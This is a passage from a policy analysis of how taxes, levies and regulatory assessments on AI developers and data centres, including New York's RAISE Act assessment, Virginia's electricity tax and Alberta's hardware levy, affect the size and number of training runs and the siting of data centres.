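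The law would then have to define a developer instead of a run. The definition needs care because a company could gain by dividing its training among subsidiaries, but lawmakers already have definitions to draw on. New York's law groups together companies under common control when it adds up their revenue. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. A yearly exemption of this kind turns the charge into a compute charge with an allowance, and developers have no reason to merge or split runs.

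### Revenue thresholds

Another approach is to exempt companies whose revenue is below a threshold. Appenzeller and Perault argue for this on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups that would be exempt. They argue that thresholds based on the compute or cost of training will catch small companies, because even a start-up may have to spend heavily on training to compete. They also think nobody can reliably divide a model's cost among the companies that contributed to it. If one developer spends $40 million on pre-training a model and another spends $10 million on fine-tuning it, it isn't clear whether the fine-tuned model should count as a $10 million model or a $50 million one.

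Appenzeller and Perault's best example is a small model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from its own larger model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000. The research behind the examples probably cost millions, and all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research probably cost close to $1 billion. The same model could therefore fall above or below almost any threshold a government might choose, depending on which costs count. They also estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run, close to what Denain and Wu found for OpenAI.

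Revenue is much easier to measure. Companies already report it for tax purposes, and it doesn't depend on how they organise their training. A company with large sales can also afford lawyers and auditors. Appenzeller and Perault accept that a revenue threshold can be too low, citing a Colorado proposal for $5 million. They seem more comfortable with a Texas proposal for $100 billion. That threshold would probably exempt every company whose main business is developing AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would do little to help a government that wanted to change how they train.

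A more basic objection to a revenue threshold is that harm doesn't depend on sales. A well-funded company with no product yet could train the most capable model in the world and owe nothing, while a company with a popular chatbot built on a modest model would pay. A revenue threshold suits a charge meant to fund a regulator, because it tracks ability to pay. Compute is a better guide for a charge meant to reduce harm, even though it is only weakly related to danger.

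Revenue thresholds also create a jump in what a company owes if the full charge is due on crossing them. But a company would find it harder to stay just below a revenue threshold, because it can control its sales much less precisely than the size of a training run. It would have to turn customers away, and if its sales were doubling every year, it would soon give up far more revenue than a $5 million charge.

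A law can set thresholds for both compute and revenue. The New York State Senate's Act uses compute to decide which models are covered and revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Only developers above its $500 million revenue threshold share the cost of the regulator. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research. A per-run charge with the same two tests would spare start-ups and small experiments, but companies that still owed the charge would have to agree with the government on how many runs they had made.

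## Charges on data centres and developers in current law and bills

From 1 January 2027, New York will bill the largest AI developers for the cost of regulating them. Virginia already taxes the electricity that data centres use, Alberta will start taxing their computer hardware at the end of December 2026, and Democratic senators have drafted a federal tax on data centre receipts. None of these charges depends on the number of training runs. Some of them make compute more expensive, which should make runs slightly smaller, and most could affect the size of data centres or the choice between owning and renting.

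| Charge | Who pays | Base | If a developer adds a run | If an operator adds a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A share of the regulator's costs | No change after the first frontier run | No change |
| Virginia, July 2026 to July 2028 | Data centres | $0.011 per kilowatt-hour | Rises with the electricity used | Rises with the electricity used |
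| Alberta, from 31 December 2026 | Grid-connected data centres of 75 megawatts or more | 2% on computer hardware | Rises only if the run needs more hardware | Rises with the hardware, if the site reaches 75 megawatts |
| Senator Wyden's draft | Data-centre operators | Gross receipts, rate undecided | Rises if the run uses more rented compute | Rises with receipts |
| Texas, since 2025 | Large sites asking to join the grid | A flat study fee of at least $100,000 | No change | Rises by the full fee |

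### New York's bill for its regulator

New York's charge is an assessment, which a regulator uses to recover its costs from the firms it supervises. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the part of the RAISE Act that creates the charge, requires the Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the Act. The Act doesn't specify what the shares must be proportional to, so the department could divide the cost equally, by revenue or by compute. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a formula.

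The charges on developers are likely to be small. The state budget includes $10.4 million to implement the Act, mostly for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*. The department may not recover all of it from developers.

The formula has a precedent in a rule, reproduced in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, under which the same department has billed cryptocurrency companies for their supervision since 2023. Each company's bill has two parts. The first pays for the hours that staff spend supervising companies. The rule sorts companies into small, medium and large groups, once by the value of the currency they hold for customers and once by their number of transactions. It assigns 60% of the hours to the large group, 30% to the medium group and 10% to the small group, and the companies in each group split their group's hours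 equally. The second part divides the department's remaining costs equally among all the companies.

The table applies three possible formulas to five hypothetical developers that share a bill of $10.4 million. For the crypto formula, it assumes that half of the bill pays for supervision and that the department classes two developers as large, two as medium and one as small, based on revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Crypto formula |
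|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $2.08 million | $5.94 million | $2.60 million |
| $200 billion | $2.08 million | $2.97 million | $2.60 million |
| $60 billion | $2.08 million | $0.89 million | $1.82 million |
| $39 billion | $2.08 million | $0.58 million | $1.82 million |
| $1 billion | $2.08 million | $0.01 million | $1.56 million |

The crypto formula is much closer to equal shares than to shares by revenue, because it splits half of the cost equally and its groups are so broad. Shares by revenue have a different problem. If the department divided the bill by the group-wide revenue that the New York State Senate used to define a large developer, a conglomerate with a modest AI laboratory would pay more than a company that only trains frontier models.

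Under all three formulas, a developer that already owes the assessment can make any number of runs of any size without paying more. But a company with more than $500 million in revenue starts to owe the assessment when it begins training its first model above 10^26 FLOP, so the assessment can affect the size of that run. In the threshold model, which priced 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million, a one-off charge of $2.08 million would lead a company that would otherwise spend up to about $131 million on the run to spend only $100 million. If the company expected to pay for five years, the same would be true of runs up to about $175 million. Very few companies can face this choice, since most companies with that much revenue and an interest in frontier training have already crossed the threshold.

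Equal shares also give developers a small incentive to merge. If two of the five developers merged, the remaining four would owe $2.6 million each, so the merged company would save about $1.6 million a year and the other three would each pay $520,000 more. That saving is too small to prompt a merger between AI companies, but equal shares could more realistically affect how a company organises itself. Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023) explains that a crypto company with several licences gets a separate bill for each one. If the department treated AI companies the same way, a group with two laboratories in separate subsidiaries would pay twice, and could avoid the second bill by combining them.

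Anecdotal evidence from crypto suggests that fixed costs per company keep small companies away. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* reports that applying for a New York licence was said to cost more than $100,000 in legal and compliance fees, and that only 25 companies had received one by 2020, although there were thousands of crypto start-ups worldwide. But many of those start-ups may never have wanted customers in New York, and others may have failed the state's inspections. These costs also predate the assessment. For an AI company with $500 million in revenue, even an equal share, $2.08 million, would be only 0.4% of revenue.

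StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second New York law that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use. An audit would be another fixed cost per developer, probably similar in size to the assessment or larger. A limit on computing resources would affect the size of runs much more than the audit or the assessment.

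### Virginia's tax on electricity

In June 2026 the Virginia legislature approved a tax of $0.011 on each kilowatt-hour that data centres use, from July 2026 until July 2028. According to the National Law Review, the tax exempts facilities whose main purpose is internet access or communications. It covers electricity that a data centre generates for itself, even from wind or solar power.

This is the enacted charge closest to a compute charge, and it is very small. If an Nvidia H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the tax is about 1.5 cents per chip-hour, or 0.8% of a $2 rental price. The tax on a run the size of Grok 4's, with 246 million chip-hours, would be about $3.8 million. The example developer with a fixed budget would still make 30 runs, each about 0.8% smaller. A per-run charge that raised the same revenue would make the developer's runs about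 1.5% larger, and neither change would be noticeable in practice.

If Virginia's tax raises more than $600 million in a fiscal year, the state returns the excess to data centres in proportion to their electricity use. The tax reaches $600 million when data centres use about 54.5 terawatt-hours in a year, equivalent to 6.2 gigawatts running constantly. Beyond that point, the effective rate is $600 million divided by total use, which would be 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour at 80 terawatt-hours and 0.6 cents at 100.

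A company that uses more electricity still pays more tax, but the extra tax per kilowatt-hour is less than the headline rate. Suppose that data centres use 80 terawatt-hours in total and one company uses 8 of them. After the refund, it pays a tenth of $600 million, which is $60 million. If it uses one more terawatt-hour, its share rises to 9/81 and it pays $66.7 million, so the extra electricity costs it 0.67 cents per kilowatt-hour in tax. A company that used half of the total would pay only 0.37 cents on the next kilowatt-hour, because it would get back about half of any increase in the refund.

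Once revenue reaches the cap, the state collects nothing from the extra terawatt-hour, and the company's additional $6.7 million goes to the other data centres as larger refunds. Expansion by one company therefore lowers the others' tax, just as a new reactor lowers the fees of existing ones. The rate falls as strain on the grid grows, which is the opposite of what a charge meant to reduce that strain should do.

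But Virginia doesn't seem to have designed the tax to reduce electricity use. The National Law Review concludes from the refund, the expiry date and the taxation of renewable power that lawmakers wanted just enough money to balance the budget. A two-year tax is also poorly suited to changing what companies build, because data centres take years to plan and operate for much longer.

Virginia's legislators had considered a much heavier charge, ending the sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. If that equipment costs $30 million per megawatt (a round figure, also used in the examples below), a 6% sales tax would come to $1.8 million per megawatt. The electricity tax on the same megawatt, running constantly, is about $96,000 a year before any refund, so it would take almost 19 years to raise as much. According to the National Law Review, Maine has repealed its exemption, and Ohio, Illinois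 and Arizona have suspended theirs. These changes have probably raised the cost of compute at new sites in those states by more than Virginia's electricity tax has in Virginia.

### Alberta's levy on hardware

Alberta's 2% levy on computer hardware takes effect on 31 December 2026 and applies to data centres that connect to the provincial grid and draw at least 75 megawatts. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, written before the province had settled the details, Alberta does not tax data-centre equipment through sales or property taxes as other places do, and wanted a way to collect revenue early.

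If hardware costs $30 million per megawatt, Alberta's 2% levy would be $600,000 per megawatt. Like any tax on chips, it affects how many chips a company buys but not how the company divides them among runs. If Alberta collects the levy every year and not only when the hardware is new, the total over a five-year life would be up to 10% of the hardware's original price.

Companies can subtract the levy from their Alberta corporate income tax, so it does not increase the total that a sufficiently profitable company pays. Alberta's general corporate tax rate is 8%, so a company needs taxable profits in the province equal to a quarter of the cost of its hardware to recover the whole levy. A data centre with $2.25 billion of hardware would owe $45 million and need about $560 million of taxable profit. Companies that make less recover only part of the levy. Mondaq contrasts this with a Canadian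 research credit that some small companies can receive in cash even if they make no profit, and notes that the province may add ways to defer payment.

Large cloud companies could use the credit to recover the levy, but an AI developer that loses money and builds its own data centre could not. This gives unprofitable developers a reason to rent from profitable companies. Effectively exempting the companies that make the most money from AI would be unusual for a charge meant to reduce harm from it.

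The 75-megawatt threshold also gives companies that can't use the credit a reason to build smaller sites. Suppose a company's gain from hardware follows the same formula as its gain from compute in the threshold model, and the 2% levy applies to all of a site's hardware once the site reaches 75 megawatts. The company would then keep a site just below 75 megawatts if it would otherwise have built one of 75 to about 101 megawatts.

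A site below the threshold is still big enough for frontier training. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 75 megawatts can power about 54,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly six weeks. A run as large as Grok 4's would take them more than six months.

Grid capacity may matter more than the levy does. Mondaq reports that Alberta's grid operator has limited connections for large loads to 1,200 megawatts through the end of 2028, after companies applied for more than 16,000. The operator uses the same 75-megawatt threshold to define a large load. A 2% levy is unlikely to leave any of this capacity unused, because other applicants would replace those it discouraged. The limit probably gives companies a stronger reason than the levy does to stay below 75 megawatts.

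The levy doesn't apply to data centres that are off the grid, which could encourage companies to generate their own power. According to Mondaq, few data centres are likely to disconnect, because most large ones want the grid as a backup and as a place to sell surplus electricity.

### Receipts and tax breaks in Congress

Senator Wyden's tax on data-centre receipts would raise prices by about 3.1% if the rate were 3%, in line with his earlier white paper, and operators passed on all of it. That is four times the effect of Virginia's electricity tax on the price of a chip-hour.

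His draft would also remove several tax breaks from data centres. Bonus depreciation is probably the most important of these for the cost of compute. It lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year it starts using it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. If a company had to deduct a fifth of the cost each year for five years, the delay would cost it about 2.9% of the price of the equipment, at the 21% federal tax rate and a discount rate of 8% a year. Losing bonus depreciation would therefore be like paying a chip tax somewhat higher than Alberta's, except that companies with no taxable profit would lose little at first.

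A narrower bill from Senator Mark Warner would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centres. Akin cites a Tax Foundation estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet's bill would deny bonus depreciation only to data centres above 50 megawatts, and would also keep them out of Opportunity Zones, areas where investors receive tax relief. By the formula used for Alberta, a 2.9% loss that begins at 50 megawatts would lead companies to build 50-megawatt sites where they would otherwise have built sites of up to 72 megawatts.

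The draft would also end the research credit for data-centre investments. Companies claim this credit for research costs, and in October 2026 House members from both parties asked the Treasury to look into reports of companies claiming it for data-centre development. To the extent that developers claim the credit for compute they use in research, losing it would raise the cost of experiments and training but not of serving customers. Ending the credit would then be more like a charge on training than the receipts tax is, though the added cost would still be proportional to spending, not to the number of runs.

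Senator Bernie Moreno's bill would impose a 100% federal tax on the incentives that states and local governments give to large AI data centres, so those governments would have no reason to offer incentives. This could change where companies build, but it would not change the cost of an additional training run at an existing site.

### Payments per megawatt and flat fees

Local governments can also ask for money before they approve a data centre. Ward (2026), in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*, reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has recommended that they seek at least $1 million per megawatt from developers of new sites. This is a starting point for negotiations, not a tax. The figure is based on the power a site would draw from the utility, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay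 $1 million*. Developers have asked for up to 9,000 megawatts from the state grid, so towns could receive about $9 billion if all of those projects went ahead on these terms.

A sum per megawatt doesn't in itself favour any size of site. One site of 200 megawatts would pay $200 million, the same as four sites of 50 megawatts combined. But each town would negotiate separately, and a company with a very large project might be able to get better terms by having several towns compete for it. The payment would be about 3% of the cost of the first set of hardware, but the building would probably last for several sets, so the effect on the price of compute would be less than 3%. Like Alberta's levy, the payment would be lower for a data centre that generates its own power.

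Flat sums per site are rarer. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, requires companies that want to connect electricity users of 75 megawatts or more to the grid to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. The state's utility regulator can lower the threshold. The fee is too small to affect whether or how large to build a site with more than $2 billion of hardware, but it can discourage speculative requests. A company that asks for connections at ten places and intends to build at one would pay at least $1 million. Boston's landing charge similarly had its clearest effect on private flights.

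Early drafts of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, may be the closest American lawmakers have come to a fixed charge per model. Developers would have had to submit a safety certification for each covered model, and a new state office could have charged a fee for each submission to cover its reasonable costs. Such a fee would have given developers a small reason to release fewer models, but it would have had less effect on the number of runs.

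### Larger sites, rented capacity and linked sites

A fixed charge on each site favours larger sites for the same reason that a fixed charge on each run favours larger runs. The effect depends on how large the charge is relative to the other costs that don't depend on the site's size, such as planning permission, land purchase and a grid connection. If those came to $50 million, a charge of $5 million per site would make sites about 10% larger under the formula for runs. If a site's size depends mainly on how much power the local grid can supply, which seems to be common now, the charge would have almost no effect on its size.

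Thresholds instead encourage companies to split their sites, and the sums can be much larger. If a company wants 350 megawatts, a flat charge of $5 million per site makes five 70-megawatt sites cost $20 million more than one large site. Under Alberta's levy, the single site would owe $210 million on $10.5 billion of hardware, while the five smaller sites would owe nothing unless the law combined them. A rule that combines sites under common control would remove this incentive, as it did for the modules at a nuclear plant. Without such a rule, a levy on large sites might mostly lead companies to build more 70-megawatt sites.

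The company would then have to decide whether to train a single model across several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centres in 2023. But chips have to exchange information constantly during training, and longer distances between chips can leave some of them waiting. If every chip lost more than about 2% of its working time this way, the wasted hardware would cost the company more than the levy.

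Most runs don't need more than one site, though. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If a tenth of a company's compute went on runs that spanned several sites, splitting its sites would be worthwhile as long as those runs wasted no more than about 20% of their chip time. The company might also make its largest run small enough to fit at one site. In that case a charge on large sites would indirectly limit the size of final runs, while experiments continued as before.

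Whether a charge favours renting compute depends on who has to pay and what is charged. A data centre with 20 tenants can divide a flat site charge among them, so a small developer does better by renting part of a large site than by running its own small one. A receipts tax favours running one's own site if it leaves out compute that a company supplies to itself. Alberta's levy would apply to a 100-megawatt data centre but not to a 20-megawatt one, so a developer with two megawatts of chips would probably pay a share of it in the larger one, directly or through the rent, but not in the smaller one.

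A charge per cluster would raise the same problem of definition as a charge per run. A company with five linked sites would owe one charge if they counted as a single cluster and five if they counted separately. It could link its sites just well enough to qualify as one cluster, or leave them separate to stay below a threshold. A charge on electricity use avoids this problem because the metered total is the same however the company connects its chips. Virginia's tax is easy to administer for that reason, even though the refund weakens its incentive.
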